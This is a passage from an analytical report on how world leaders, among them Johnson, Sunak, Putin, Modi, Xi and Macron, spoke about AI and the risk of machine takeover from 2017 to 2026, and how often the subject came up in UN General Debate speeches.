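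Delegates discussed climate change, health, access to data and the future of the internet, mostly looking five to ten years ahead. The closing statement contains nothing about machine takeover, although Dorries had told delegates that almost all experts expected machines to be more intelligent than humans within this century. She then moved on to misinformation, online abuse and repressive governments. Dorries was a minister, so she is not one of the leaders this report covers. Her forecast was bolder than anything Johnson had said about AI, but it seems to have had no more effect than his remarks.

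### One sentence in the National AI Strategy

Unlike Johnson's speech, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* treated machine takeover as a serious risk. It was published on 22 September 2021, almost two years after the speech, and Johnson addressed the General Assembly again that evening, this time about climate change. Near its end, the strategy says the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. A non-aligned system has goals that differ from what people want, so the sentence covers takeover without using the word.

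In an earlier passage, the British officials conceded that the promises of AI had always seemed to be about 20 years away. Obama's council had given this in 2016 as one reason for letting long-term fears have little impact on policy. The British officials drew a different conclusion. General AI might seem like science fiction, they wrote, but concern about safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". They took the "firm stance" that the government should watch the technology's development, take the possibility of general AI seriously and steer the technology in a "human-aligned direction".

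The Office for AI, the team responsible for AI policy across government, was to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks and find out whether the government had enough technical expertise. Within six months, officials were to set up a function for spotting AI safety problems in advance. Over a longer period, they would work with the armed forces, the security services and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

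This went further than Obama's council, which had recommended keeping a list of milestones without a deadline. But it was a small part of a strategy to make Britain an "AI superpower" with the "most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". Officials said the government had invested £2.3 billion in AI since 2014, but they set aside no specific sum for the work on long-term risk.

Nothing known connects Johnson's joke to this sentence, and no official has described being told to act on the speech. The strategy's account of its own origins goes back to an industrial strategy of 2017 and a deal with the AI industry in 2018. It gives most of the credit to the AI Council, an independent advisory group that called for a national strategy in January 2021, and does not mention the UN speech. Dorries and the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, signed the foreword.

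A more likely source for the passage on general AI is a 2016 article, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell's reply to Oren Etzioni. Officials cited it to show that concern had spread beyond the fringes. Obama's advisers had sided with the sceptics in this debate among researchers, but the British government, at least on paper, sided with those who were worried. Cummings's lobbying may have helped, although he was still complaining about the government's indifference three months before the strategy appeared.

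The serious part of Johnson's speech is more likely to have had a lasting influence. The strategy commits Britain to resisting the use of AI "in the service of authoritarianism and repression" and to playing a larger part in setting global technical standards, both of which Johnson had called for in New York. But the speech and the strategy may both reflect views that officials already held.

### Sunak and Bletchley Park

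Rishi Sunak, who became prime minister in October 2022, spoke about superintelligence like a leader who meant to act on it. O'Shaughnessy notes that he referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies in 2023. In a prepared speech that October, he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet.

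Sunak backed up the warning by announcing an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The UK Government also published a paper on the risks of the most advanced systems. It described five scenarios for 2030 and argued that a model's danger depends on what it can do and how people use it, whether or not it counts as general AI. On 1 and 2 November, Sunak hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm.

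He does well on all four tests, because he spoke from a script, named a specific action, followed through within weeks and kept returning to the subject. Johnson's remark about Terminators passes only the first. The comparison is a little unfair to Johnson, because by 2023 ChatGPT had led voters, companies and other governments to expect a prime minister to have a view on AI. Still, Johnson could have turned the joke into a signal by adding one sentence promising that the London summit would discuss how to keep advanced AI under control.

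Before Sunak's summit took place, O'Shaughnessy objected that its organisers had centred it on "safety", a word often associated with superintelligence, at the expense of democracy, privacy, jobs and human rights. Apart from jobs, those were Johnson's main concerns in 2019. Both prime ministers invited the world to Britain to discuss dangerous technology, but Sunak centred his meeting on the one danger that Johnson had only joked about.

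### Since then

In his 2019 speech, Johnson described an Alexa that clucked its tongue and stamped its foot. In a 2025 interview, he said that he loved ChatGPT, consulted it while writing books and enjoyed the way it praised his questions.

British policy in 2026 continues to combine enthusiasm for AI with concern about its safety. The government's 2025 *AI Opportunities Action Plan* focuses on economic growth but also claims global leadership on AI safety. The government has moved from relying on existing regulators towards promising new legislation, and Sunak's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests the most capable models.

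## Putin in 2020: a machine uprising and a machine president

In 2017 Putin asked in passing when AI would "eat us". On 4 December 2020 he spoke at length about whether machines could rebel and whether one could become president. He was appearing by video link at AI Journey, the annual conference of the state-controlled bank Sberbank. Few serving leaders spoke about strong AI for so long before ChatGPT.

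German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, moderated. Putin first answered him off the cuff, then gave what was clearly a prepared speech with improvised asides. Afterwards he took questions, including one from a machine. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from an American research organisation that works for the US Navy, reprints most of the Kremlin's English text.

### "Can machines stage an uprising?"

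Putin opened by calling AI the basis for another leap forward in human history. Then he said, "Can machines stage an uprising?" He was apparently repeating Gref's first question, which he mentioned again a little later.

Putin answered that strong AI ("powerful intelligence" in the Kremlin's English) implied machines that teach themselves. He said it carried dangers, as the internet did, and that the laws and moral standards humanity had worked out over millennia should apply to AI as they did to everything else. He said each person would decide how carefully to use it, just as people decided how to use nuclear energy and military inventions. He concluded that people should bear the risks in mind and think in advance about how to neutralise them. The state news agency TASS used this advice for its headline, *Putin calls for analysis of all AI-related risks*.

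Putin never said whether machines could stage an uprising. The first part of his answer suggests how one might start, because a machine that teaches itself may learn things its makers did not intend. The second part is about careless or malicious people. Laws restrain people by threatening punishment, which affects a machine only through its owner. Obama had made a similar shift in 2016, from discussing a program that teaches itself to discussing the hackers who might use one.

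Putin used the nuclear comparison only to say that everything depends on the user. He could also have used it to argue for regulating strong AI. Operators can lose control of a reactor, as they did at Chernobyl in 1986, and governments license nuclear plants, inspect them and require systems that shut them down.

### Who controls whom

Early in the speech, Putin said that AI "will never replace humans". He added that "machines will control people to a large extent", as many modern devices already did, but that "in the final analysis, people must control these machines".

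The first half of that sentence is less startling in Russian. The extracts that a Russian trade magazine printed in 2022 use the verb *kontrolirovat'* in both halves. It can mean to control, but it often means to check or monitor. Putin was comparing AI to ordinary devices, so he may have meant only that machines would monitor people and that people must monitor the machines.

Putin used stronger verbs a few minutes later. "We need to learn how to control artificial intelligence," he said, and explained that this was what he had meant by people controlling machines. The Russian verb for "control" here is *upravlyat'*, to steer or manage. He added that people needed to "master" one of the greatest technologies they had ever created. The Russian for "master" is *podchinit' sebe*, which means to make something submit to you.

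Putin's remark that people need to learn how to control AI was the most serious thing he said about the subject that day. It implies that they do not yet fully know how, as researchers worried about superintelligence had been saying for years. But he had just said that progress was irreversible and that nobody could reject it, so stopping until people had learned was not an option for him. His advice on how to learn was to be "bold, competent and forward-looking", and he did not mention research on the problem.

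He did ask for research on strong AI itself, giving it as the example of a field that scientists should explore boldly even though its prospects were still intangible. He said that with strong AI, "the machine itself will solve any issues better than a human", teach itself and constantly improve. He expected "incredible discoveries" from it.

That description goes further than general AI. A machine that is better than people at everything and keeps improving resembles the one in I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. The description is also hard to reconcile with the promise that AI will never replace humans. Putin may have meant that people would keep their authority even after machines surpassed their abilities. If so, the promise depends on people learning to control the machines, which he said they still had to do.

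### A question from GPT-3

During the discussion, a virtual assistant called Afina (the Russian form of Athena) asked Putin whether AI could become president. "I hope not. At any rate, not yet," he replied, according to Interfax's *Putin explains why AI cannot yet run country* (2020).

Putin said that AI has no heart, soul, compassion or conscience, and that these matter greatly in people whom citizens have given special powers. He said presidents sometimes have to make decisions that look irrational, for example on pensions or health care, because they must consider history, culture and what people expect. In his view, a human president can justify such decisions because he makes them in the interests of "living human beings, not machines". Putin thought AI could still be a good helper and teacher, even for a head of state, and told Afina he very much hoped its "colleagues" would remember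 their responsibility if they ever worked with one.

These are reasons why a machine would make a bad president, but they don't show that one couldn't take power. People who worry about a takeover don't expect it to happen through an election, and a very capable machine without compassion or conscience is roughly what they fear.

On 29 December Gref said that the question had come from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model and a forerunner of the one behind ChatGPT. In TASS's *Artificial intelligence generates question to Putin regarding AI becoming president*, he said that Sberbank had told the model to produce a question that would interest both people and AI. The model generated three and marked one as the priority, which Sberbank used.

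The story is not evidence that GPT-3 had ambitions, because a language model generates text that resembles its training data, and people have written a great deal about machines in power. Sberbank's staff also set the task and decided to present the result to the president. Sberbank had AI products to promote, and an exchange between Putin and a talking machine was good publicity. The uprising question apparently came from Gref as well, so Putin's long answers are weaker evidence of his own interest in machine takeover than they seem.

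### Machines as young children

A scientist from Switzerland then compared AI machines to young children who gradually expand their skills. Interfax does not name the scientist, but he was probably Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. Indian Defence Industries' *Russian Sberbank hosts AI conference* lists him among the confirmed speakers, and TASS describes him as a German scientist based in Switzerland whom Sberbank had invited to be honorary science director of a new AI institute. Gref had announced the institute the day before Putin spoke, and its main mission was to support research to create general AI.

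Putin noticed a problem with the comparison. He said that these children would grow up and "create a certain new environment for humankind", which people had to take into account. He also pointed out that young children cannot be elected president. That remark let him avoid the question, but it is reassuring only until the children grow up, which by his own account they will. He seems to have recognized this. He asked the scientist to agree that AI coming to power was "currently irrelevant", and added, "But we shall see."

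### What he ordered

Putin's speech also contained instructions to the government, and these had deadlines and subjects that officials could act on.

- The government was to send parliament bills on experimental legal regimes, under which companies could try out AI in particular sectors.
- It was to adopt a digital transformation strategy for ten key sectors of the economy and social services "very soon", with practical measures to introduce AI. Regions and industries were to have programmes of their own.
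- By the end of March 2021 it was to have a draft law giving developers of neural networks access to large data sets, including the state's, while preventing leaks of personal data.
- Universities were to update their teaching of mathematics, computer science and related subjects by the next academic year. Future doctors, teachers, agronomists and lawyers were to study AI, and schools were to teach mathematics and computer science better.

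Putin also backed incentives that officials were already drafting to encourage private investment in Russian AI. He reminded his audience that taxes on technology companies were about to fall.

None of these orders dealt with an uprising or with learning to control strong AI. The trial regimes come nearest, because a limited trial can reveal a fault before millions of people depend on a system, but their purpose was to stop the law from holding up new technology. Putin complained that many technical solutions were well ahead of the regulations, and told the government to remove obstacles, including ones that had not yet arisen. The order on data protected people from leaks. Putin had asked everyone to think in advance about how to neutralise the risks of strong AI, but he did not assign anyone to do it.

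The budget had the same priorities. That month the government approved 36.3 billion roubles for its AI project for 2021 to 2024, roughly half a billion dollars at the time. Sberbank's first draft had asked for 120 billion, and one commentator cited by CNA blamed the pandemic for the cut. More than four-fifths of the money was for pilot projects, research centres, grants to small companies and AI hardware. Officials set aside 240 million roubles for technical standards and 300 million for a campaign to increase public confidence in AI, meant to reach 32 million people. They budgeted 900 million for several activities, including public discussion of AI ethics, a web portal and an index of how ready companies were to adopt AI. CNA's breakdown, which accounts for nearly all the money, has no item for keeping advanced systems under control.

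Putin was much more emphatic about a different danger, that of falling behind in technology. TASS's *Artificial intelligence is not about hype* reports that he told officials, company heads and university rectors he wanted them to hear him, because whole countries had "slept through" a technological breakthrough and been swept off the historical stage overnight. The same fear was behind his 2017 remark about the ruler of the world, and his orders were well suited to it.

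### Tokayev's pact for machines

Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, joined the same discussion. According to his office, he said that new technologies were leading people quickly into a new world, and that whether it would be "beautiful or frightening" depended on engineers, economists and above all politicians (President of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan President participated in the International Conference “Artificial Intelligence Journey”*, 2020).

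Most of the risks he described came from how people use technology. Companies and governments were processing private data. States could use AI as a weapon, and countries, blocs or even corporations with advanced technology might claim a special status and dictate terms to others. Like Putin, he feared that someone else would monopolize the technology, and Kazakhstan had even less chance than Russia of gaining a monopoly itself.

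Tokayev suggested that politicians consider a memorandum against using AI to harm people or violate their rights. It would be a moral pact for humans and a "categorical imperative for AI and its developers". "Categorical imperative" is Immanuel Kant's term for a moral rule that binds without exceptions, and Tokayev applied it to machines as well as to the people who build them. He added that the thought processes of machines and robots should develop "exclusively in a constructive direction".

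That last sentence is about how a machine thinks, regardless of who uses it, so it touches on alignment more directly than anything Putin said that day. Tokayev did not explain how developers could ensure that a machine thinks as he described, and a memorandum would not provide a method. He was only inviting other politicians to think about the idea, and it is unclear whether his government pursued it further. The Kazakh plans he described were for online public services, a research institute and a national group of AI laboratories.

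### The ethics code of October 2021

Putin also spoke about the importance of a moral and ethical code for AI, according to CNA's summary. Less than 11 months later, on 26 October 2021, Russian companies and research organisations signed one in Moscow. Sber (as Sberbank now called itself) and Yandex were among the first signatories.

One short provision of the code addresses strong AI and recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve itself. It encourages developers to cooperate in identifying ways strong AI might be created and preventing the threats it could pose, and it puts the use of strong AI under state control. Other provisions call for human supervision of AI systems, direct developers not to delegate moral choices to them, and require that a person always answer for the consequences.

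This was an advance on the 2019 strategy, which had hardly mentioned the dangers of strong AI. It is also the closest thing to action on Putin's remarks about an uprising, made well under two years earlier. But the code is voluntary and covers only civilian AI. The provision on strong AI does not create a body to look for threats or describe a test for dangerous systems. It puts strong AI under state control without specifying how people would keep control of it.

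It is also unclear whether Putin was the reason the code included a provision on strong AI. Many countries and companies were writing AI ethics codes at the time, and the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the subject that November. Putin had discussed the danger at some length and Johnson had only joked about it, but Britain's national strategy included a few cautious lines about it five weeks before the Russian code. By 2021 the concern had probably spread enough among researchers that officials would have included it regardless of what their leaders had said.

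### Strong AI as an aim, 2021 and 2022

Putin returned to AI Journey on 12 November 2021, less than three weeks after the signing. In the remarks that CNA (2021) quotes, he again treated strong AI as something to build. He said that Russia's AI education aimed to create a system of research combining the natural sciences and the humanities, which was "indispensable for developing strong artificial intelligence".

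Sber had similar plans. According to Financial IT's *Artificial Intelligence Journey, Sber’s International AI/DS Conference, Opens*, the new Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, with Schmidhuber as its chief scientific adviser, was due to present its first results at the same conference. It appears to be the institute that Gref had announced a year earlier.

In November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Putin attended the conference's main discussion, which Business Report (2022) calls "AI technology for economic growth".

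### After ChatGPT

Putin extended his nuclear comparison in February 2024, in an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He said that people could no more stop AI research than they could once have stopped gunpowder. But he noted that the nuclear powers had begun to come to terms once they felt that their weapons threatened humanity's existence, and he expected countries to reach an international agreement on AI once they saw a threat from its uncontrolled development. This was a better use of the comparison than in 2020, because it pointed to rules between states. However, those rules would come only after everybody had seen the danger, which could be too late if strong AI improves itself as quickly as Good expected.

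At AI Journey on 11 December 2024, Putin said that a growing number of experts expected progress in machine reasoning to lead "in the foreseeable future" to strong AI. He now defined strong AI as technology that surpasses people in key activities. The wording comes from the Kremlin's transcript, President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). The headline of TASS's *Putin says 'strong AI' may appear soon* is a little stronger than what he said, because he gave no date and attributed the forecast to others. He also admitted that he had thought machines could not replace the human sense of beauty in creative work, but said "these boundaries are being erased now".

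Putin concluded from the forecast that Russians had a duty to be "equal participants in the global race to create a strong artificial intelligence". He wanted Russia to have its own models because a model's makers build their values and culture into it, and he called this a matter of "worldview sovereignty". He noted that mostly humans laid down the principles behind AI, at least for the time being, but he did not say what would happen to a country's sovereignty when that changed.

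Putin also proposed an international meeting in Russia to discuss the future of AI and respond promptly to new risks. Like Obama's benchmarks, the meeting was meant as a way to look ahead together. Obama had thought there were decades to do this, but Putin made his proposal in the same speech in which he urged Russia to race.

In 2025 and 2026 Putin often talked about AI's effects on its users. At AI Journey in November 2025 he complained that pupils could answer any teacher's question by pressing a button, without thinking, according to TASS's *Putin explains why young people need to learn languages*. In Novosibirsk in August 2026 he told students and teachers that AI might divide humanity into an intellectual elite and people who "just press buttons", whose grey matter would gradually shrink. Nemoskva's *Gray matter is shrinking* (2026) also reports that when he asked there about the dangers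 of AI, a young scientist replied, "You have nothing to fear." The head of Yandex had been just as reassuring in 2017.

Putin's speech at AI Journey on 26 November 2026, with Tokayev again taking part, came closer to the question of control. He said that AI had reached "a qualitatively different level of autonomy", RIA Novosti reported. Models that had only answered questions a couple of years earlier now served as the brains of agents, which plan work, use other devices and correct their own mistakes to reach a goal a person has set. He warned that AI with unrestricted access to information systems could greatly magnify the effects of human error and malice, according to the news site Life.ru. The business daily Vedomosti reported that he wanted to protect critical infrastructure from incidents involving AI.

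He still described AI as a tool. He said it could become an even more powerful one in human hands, for creating things or for doing harm, including in war. (RIA Novosti changed *orudie*, a tool, to *oruzhie*, a weapon, in its headline.) He made the same argument about nuclear energy in 2020. The argument fits autonomous agents less well than it fitted the software of that year, because an agent chooses many of the steps between the person's goal and the result.

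One of his demands concerned the systems themselves. RT reported that he wanted Russia to control the safety, quality and behaviour of its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build other products. He was asking for national control, as he had since 2017, but a government that wants to check how its models behave will at least need people who can test them. He also proposed updating the 2019 strategy.

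## What other leaders said from 2017 to 2022, and how often takeover came up

Nearly all the leaders who gave well-known speeches on AI between 2017 and 2022 discussed its dangers. They usually meant lost jobs, biased algorithms, misuse of personal data or dependence on foreign technology. Few discussed machines that might surpass people. Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, came closest, two months before Putin talked about a machine uprising.

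### Modi's "intellectual edge over machines"

On 18 February 2018 Modi opened the Wadhwani Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Mumbai, which aims to use AI to help the poor. He said there were rising fears of "human redundancy" because of "a competition between the mind and the machine", according to narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated Wadhwani Institute of Artificial Intelligence*. He called these fears "neither un-founded nor new".

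Modi was talking about work, though the phrase would also suit a speech about superintelligence. He said that new technology had always created more opportunities than it destroyed, and that human ingenuity would continue to prevail. This is a reasonable answer to fears about specialised AI, because people who lose one kind of work to a machine can move to work that it can't do. General AI would largely remove that option, since by definition it could do the other intellectual work too.

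Modi also said that human intentions would determine what came of AI. Putin assumed much the same in 2020 when he compared AI to nuclear energy.

Modi went further on 5 October 2020, when he opened RAISE, an Indian summit on responsible AI. He said that the tools people made had now "acquired the power to learn and think". He asked how people would "retain this intellectual edge over machines", and said they should ensure that "human intelligence is always a few steps ahead of AI". The quotations come from *Text of PM's address at the inauguration of 'Responsible AI for Social Empowerment 2020' Summit* (Embassy of India, Cairo, 2020).

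He was talking about how capable machines might become, regardless of who owned them, and he did not joke or mention a film. He also treated the human lead over machines as something people had to protect. This is hard to reconcile with his preceding sentences, in which he called creativity and emotion a "unique advantage over machines" and said that even the smartest AI could not solve humanity's problems without human intellect and empathy. If that were certain to remain true, people would not need to protect their lead.

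People could stay ahead either by holding machines back or by becoming more capable themselves. Modi suggested only that people think about how AI could help them increase their capacities. This may not be enough, because a good AI assistant lets a person do more, but as it improves it also does more of the work, and eventually the person may add very little. People had lost their lead over machines in Go four years before Modi's remarks.

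Modi proposed no limit on what anyone could build, although his aim, taken literally, would rule out general AI. The Russian strategy of 2019, by contrast, made strong AI a research goal. In the same speech Modi said he wanted India to become "a global hub for AI" and described a national AI programme for solving social problems. He also suggested keeping records on every child from early childhood to adulthood, so that a system could report on the child's aptitudes. At the United Nations the year before, Johnson had given that kind of record-keeping as an example of what to fear.

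Modi asked for protection from more familiar dangers. He wanted transparent algorithms, accountability, and safeguards against "non-state actors" who might turn AI into a weapon, a phrase that leaves out governments. His remark about staying ahead passes the test of a prepared script, and he had raised a similar theme in 2018. But he named no action India would take to stay a few steps ahead of the machines. The courses and programmes he listed were about spreading AI, which India meant to adopt quickly.

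### What Xi meant by "controllable"

Xi Jinping, the president of China and head of its Communist Party, chaired a study session on AI for the party's Politburo on 31 October 2018. Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, gave the lecture, and Xi then spoke. The state news agency Xinhua published a long summary, which DigiChina translated into English (*Translation*, 2018).

Xi talked mainly about competition. He said developing AI faster would help China take the initiative in global science and technology. He told scientists to charge into the "no man's land" beyond the current frontier, and wanted the most important technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Putin had similar reasons for wanting Russia to build its own AI.

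Towards the end, Xi called for analysis and prevention of "potential risks" and said that China must ensure AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He did not explain what the risks were. "Controllable" could mean that machines obey their operators or that foreigners can't cut off the technology. The official summary of another Politburo session on AI, in April 2025, used the phrase "autonomously controllable" about a system that would be based on Chinese-made chips and software. The translation is by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

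In 2018 Xi used "controllable" alongside "secure" and "reliable", so he was probably thinking of how the technology behaves. Even so, any engineer would require the same of a lift or a power station. The requirement covers machine takeover only in the sense that it covers every failure of control, and the summary does not suggest that Xi expected machines to surpass people.

Xi's words are a better signal than most speeches because he spoke at a study session. DigiChina quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote that the leadership uses these sessions partly to send signals to lower officials and to build agreement at the top. Xi told officials at every level to study AI and give it more support. He also asked for research on its legal, ethical and social problems, and for laws to deal with them. Officials could tell that they should help the industry grow, but they had to work out the specific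 risks themselves.

China had already published its national AI plan in July 2017, so the session reinforced existing policy. CSET's translators note that it was the only Politburo study session on AI before the one in 2025.

### Macron and companies "too big to be governed"

Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, gave his best-known interview on AI to *WIRED*, as Obama had. It came out at the end of March 2018, just after Macron had launched a national AI strategy. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, wrote that Macron had "come to obsess over artificial intelligence" in the previous year, in a shortened version titled *For the president of France, AI is the next revolution* (Thompson, 2018).

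Macron was more alarmed than Modi or Xi, though about different things. He said that AI could "totally dismantle our national cohesion and the way we live together". In an extract reproduced in *Macron on AI*, he explained how this might happen through health data. France would open its medical records to researchers, who could use them to predict illness and tailor treatment. But someone could also sell the data to an insurer, which could then select customers by their risk of illness. He concluded that the technological revolution was "in fact a political revolution".

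Macron worried about losing control of such choices to companies and foreign states, rather than to machines. He said that private companies made them in the United States, and that in China they were made by a government "whose principles and values are not ours". He argued that Europe had to take part in developing AI if it wanted a say in the rules. He also called the largest American technology companies "too big to be governed" and thought the United States might one day decide to break them up.

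He also rejected two ways of handing decisions to machines. Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) reports that he was "dead against" letting AI kill, because somebody always had to take responsibility. He dismissed cars without human drivers as "pure imagination", since people would have to make "the critical choice at critical moments", as they do in aircraft. In both cases he wanted to keep a person in the loop, which was also the lesson of *WarGames*, but his objection to AI weapons was about responsibility for deaths rather than weapons escaping their commanders.

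The president's belief that a car would always need a driver suggests that he underestimated how much machines would soon do alone. Driverless taxis were carrying members of the public around Phoenix, Arizona, by the end of 2020. His belief also gave him little reason to plan for a machine that could run a company or a laboratory.

The widely quoted parts of the interview contain nothing about superintelligence. Science Trends' *French President Emmanuel Macron Charts Out France's Approach To Artificial Intelligence* adds its own commentary on the risk that countries will neglect safety to win a race, citing Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and a reader could easily mistake this for part of the interview. Macron himself said that competition between countries would be "very intense" and that he hoped cooperation would win.

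Macron's remarks clearly signalled the policy he had. The government promised €1.5 billion over five years, according to Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence*. He also said the state would open up its own algorithms, and those of companies that received public money, so people could check them for bias. This would help someone who had been refused a university place or a benefit, but it would help much less with a system whose makers couldn't tell from its code what it would do.

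### May at Davos, and some shorter remarks

Theresa May, Johnson's predecessor as British prime minister, talked about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 25 January 2018. *PM's speech at Davos 2018* (2018) mentions AI eleven times, mostly to praise what it could do for patients, road safety and British business. She acknowledged that many people feared losing their jobs and worried that others might exploit new technology with "malevolent intentions". The only specific fault she mentioned in AI itself was that algorithms might perpetuate "the human biases of their developers".

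May named DeepMind as a British success without mentioning that its founders had set out to build general AI. She promised £45 million for doctoral students in AI and related subjects, and said that a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would work with other countries on the safe and ethical use of AI. Johnson's speech the following year mentioned Terminators, which hers did not, but contained no policy on AI.

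Other leaders kept to narrower worries:

- Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, said in 2016 that algorithms which are not transparent "can lead to a distortion of our perception", as EPIC's *French President* (2018) recalls. She was concerned about what people get to read.
- Donald Trump told the United Nations in 2019 that "totalitarian ideologies, combined with modern technology" could produce new forms of domination. People do the dominating in that sentence.
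- Shinzo Abe of Japan used a speech at Davos in January 2019 to call for trusted flows of data between countries.
- Justin Trudeau of Canada joined Macron in 2018 in proposing an international panel on AI.

### The General Debate as a sample

The General Debate of the UN General Assembly is a better sample than famous speeches, which are biased because journalists choose which ones to report. Each September, every member state may send a leader, minister or ambassador to speak on any subject. Johnson gave his 2019 speech there.

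The University of Birmingham's *United Nations General Debate Corpus* has searchable transcripts of the speeches since 1946. Baturo and colleagues, in *Understanding state preferences with text as data*, argue that researchers can use such speeches to measure what governments want, rather than relying on a single kind of behaviour. A leader's silence about AI in the debate is weaker evidence than a statement about it, because time is short and a leader may discuss AI only at home, as Putin did in Yaroslavl.

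Digital Watch, an observatory run by the Swiss-based organisation Diplo, has counted speeches that touch on any digital subject, from broadband to cybercrime. The figures for 2017 to 2019 come from Digital Watch's *Digital policy on the agenda of the UN General Assembly's 74th session* (2019), and the 2022 figure comes from its *UNGA 77 in brief*. Counts of speeches on AI are rarer. AP's *AI is on the world's mind* gives three for 2017, and Digital Watch's *Weekly newsletter* (2023) gives 39 for 2023. A dash means no count is known.

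| Year | Speeches on digital subjects | Speeches on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 47 | 3 |
| 2018 | 63 | – |
| 2019 | 84 | – |
| 2022 | 92 | – |
| 2023 | 94 | 39 |

AP put the 2023 figure at only "more than 20", so the two organisations probably counted differently. The number of speakers on digital subjects hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, but Digital Watch found a sharp rise in the number who discussed AI. ChatGPT seems to have shifted leaders' attention to AI more than it changed the number who talked about technology.

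No one has published a count of the speeches that mention loss of control or superintelligence. The UN General Debates from 2015 to 2022 contain roughly 1,500 speeches, and the evidence here comes from surveys and extracts that cover only some of them. According to *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later recalled that only two other leaders had "uttered the term" AI in 2017. If he was right, at most two national speakers, about 1 per cent, could have warned about AI by name that year.

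In 2018 Guterres called the prospect of machines with the power to take human life "morally repugnant", but he was talking about weapons, and he does not lead a government. Macron wanted to reconcile AI with ethical rules, May mentioned it as a source of jobs, and Namibia's speaker hoped it would bring young people opportunities. President Kersti Kaljulaid of Estonia came closer to discussing catastrophe when she said that good international law should let humanity "avoid Armageddon scenarios", but she meant new technologies in general, and thought that they mostly made conventional risks worse.

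In 2019 Slovenia's speaker cited estimates that AI would do as much as 80 per cent of future work. Ten speakers raised the use of digital technology as a weapon. Digital Watch complained that most statements that year were general, with few concrete proposals. Its review does not mention Johnson, whose speech was almost entirely about technology, so it could easily have missed a less famous leader's passing remark about rogue machines.

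The 2022 debate was two months before ChatGPT appeared. The Philippines wanted legal rules to prevent AI from being used as a weapon and worried about automation displacing workers, while Rwanda saw a use for AI in peacebuilding. None of these surveys or extracts refers to machine takeover as plainly as Johnson's joke did. A full search of the transcripts might find a few more references, but the subject was clearly rare.

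### Why so few leaders raised it

Leaders say nothing about most subjects, so their silence on machine takeover needs explaining only because Musk, Hawking and others had made warnings about it famous by 2015.

Many advisers thought general AI was remote. Obama's science council had put it at least decades away. French parliamentarians had called for "demystified" AI in a 2017 report, according to the record of a parliamentary hearing (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018). Macron stressed the present when he launched his strategy, saying that the AI revolution "won't happen in 50 or 60 years" (translated in Digital Watch, *French president launches national AI strategy*). But advice can't be the whole explanation. Obama talked about general AI even though his advisers thought it distant, and Johnson hardly did even though Cummings thought it urgent.

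Fear of ridicule may have kept some leaders quiet, but this is hard to document because they would be unlikely to admit it. The best evidence is indirect. Obama brought up *The Matrix*, Johnson mentioned Terminators, and Putin asked when AI would "eat us". A joke lets a politician mention a strange idea without having to defend it. But Modi spoke seriously about keeping ahead of machines, and there is no sign that it harmed him.

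More pressing problems took up time in the UN General Debate. Speakers discussed digital subjects less often in 2020, when they concentrated on COVID-19. Russia's invasion of Ukraine dominated the 2022 debate, and many leaders saw it as a threat to the whole international security order, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The 2022 United Nations General Debate*. Leaders who did discuss digital subjects could raise harms that voters already knew about instead of takeover. In 2019, 23 speakers raised cybersecurity and 41 discussed technology's effect on development.

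Leaders also wanted investment. VOA's *With New Plan, Macron Wants France to Win AI 'Arms Race'* (2018) quotes the complaint that France had "missed the boat" on recent technological revolutions. BBC's *UK PM seeks 'safe and ethical' artificial intelligence* points out that Google had chosen France for a new research centre days before May told Davos that Britain should be the place to set up an AI business. At the French parliamentary hearing, a speaker praised Macron's launch for giving a "very positive image" of the country, an image that a warning about human extinction would have spoiled.

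Yet the same leaders talked freely about bias, privacy and terrorism. They could argue that good rules on these dangers would earn the public's trust and make their country a better place to invest. May called her government's digital principles "profoundly pro-business". It was harder to offer investors a national solution to machine takeover, at least until Sunak made AI safety part of Britain's appeal in 2023.

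The debates after ChatGPT are a rough test of these explanations. In 2023 governments still wanted investment and the war in Ukraine continued, but some speakers raised the risk to humanity's existence. Britain and Israel called for serious international action, though Malta's speaker was dismissive. Speakers discussed existential threats again in 2024, according to Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence at 2024 United Nations*. Competing worries and the wish for investment therefore can't explain most of the earlier silence.

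ChatGPT made advanced AI seem closer and made worrying about it more respectable. Because both changed at once, the test can't show which had mattered more. ChatGPT also gave leaders an audience that expected them to have a view. Before ChatGPT, even Putin's long discussion of a machine uprising began with a question from the head of a bank.
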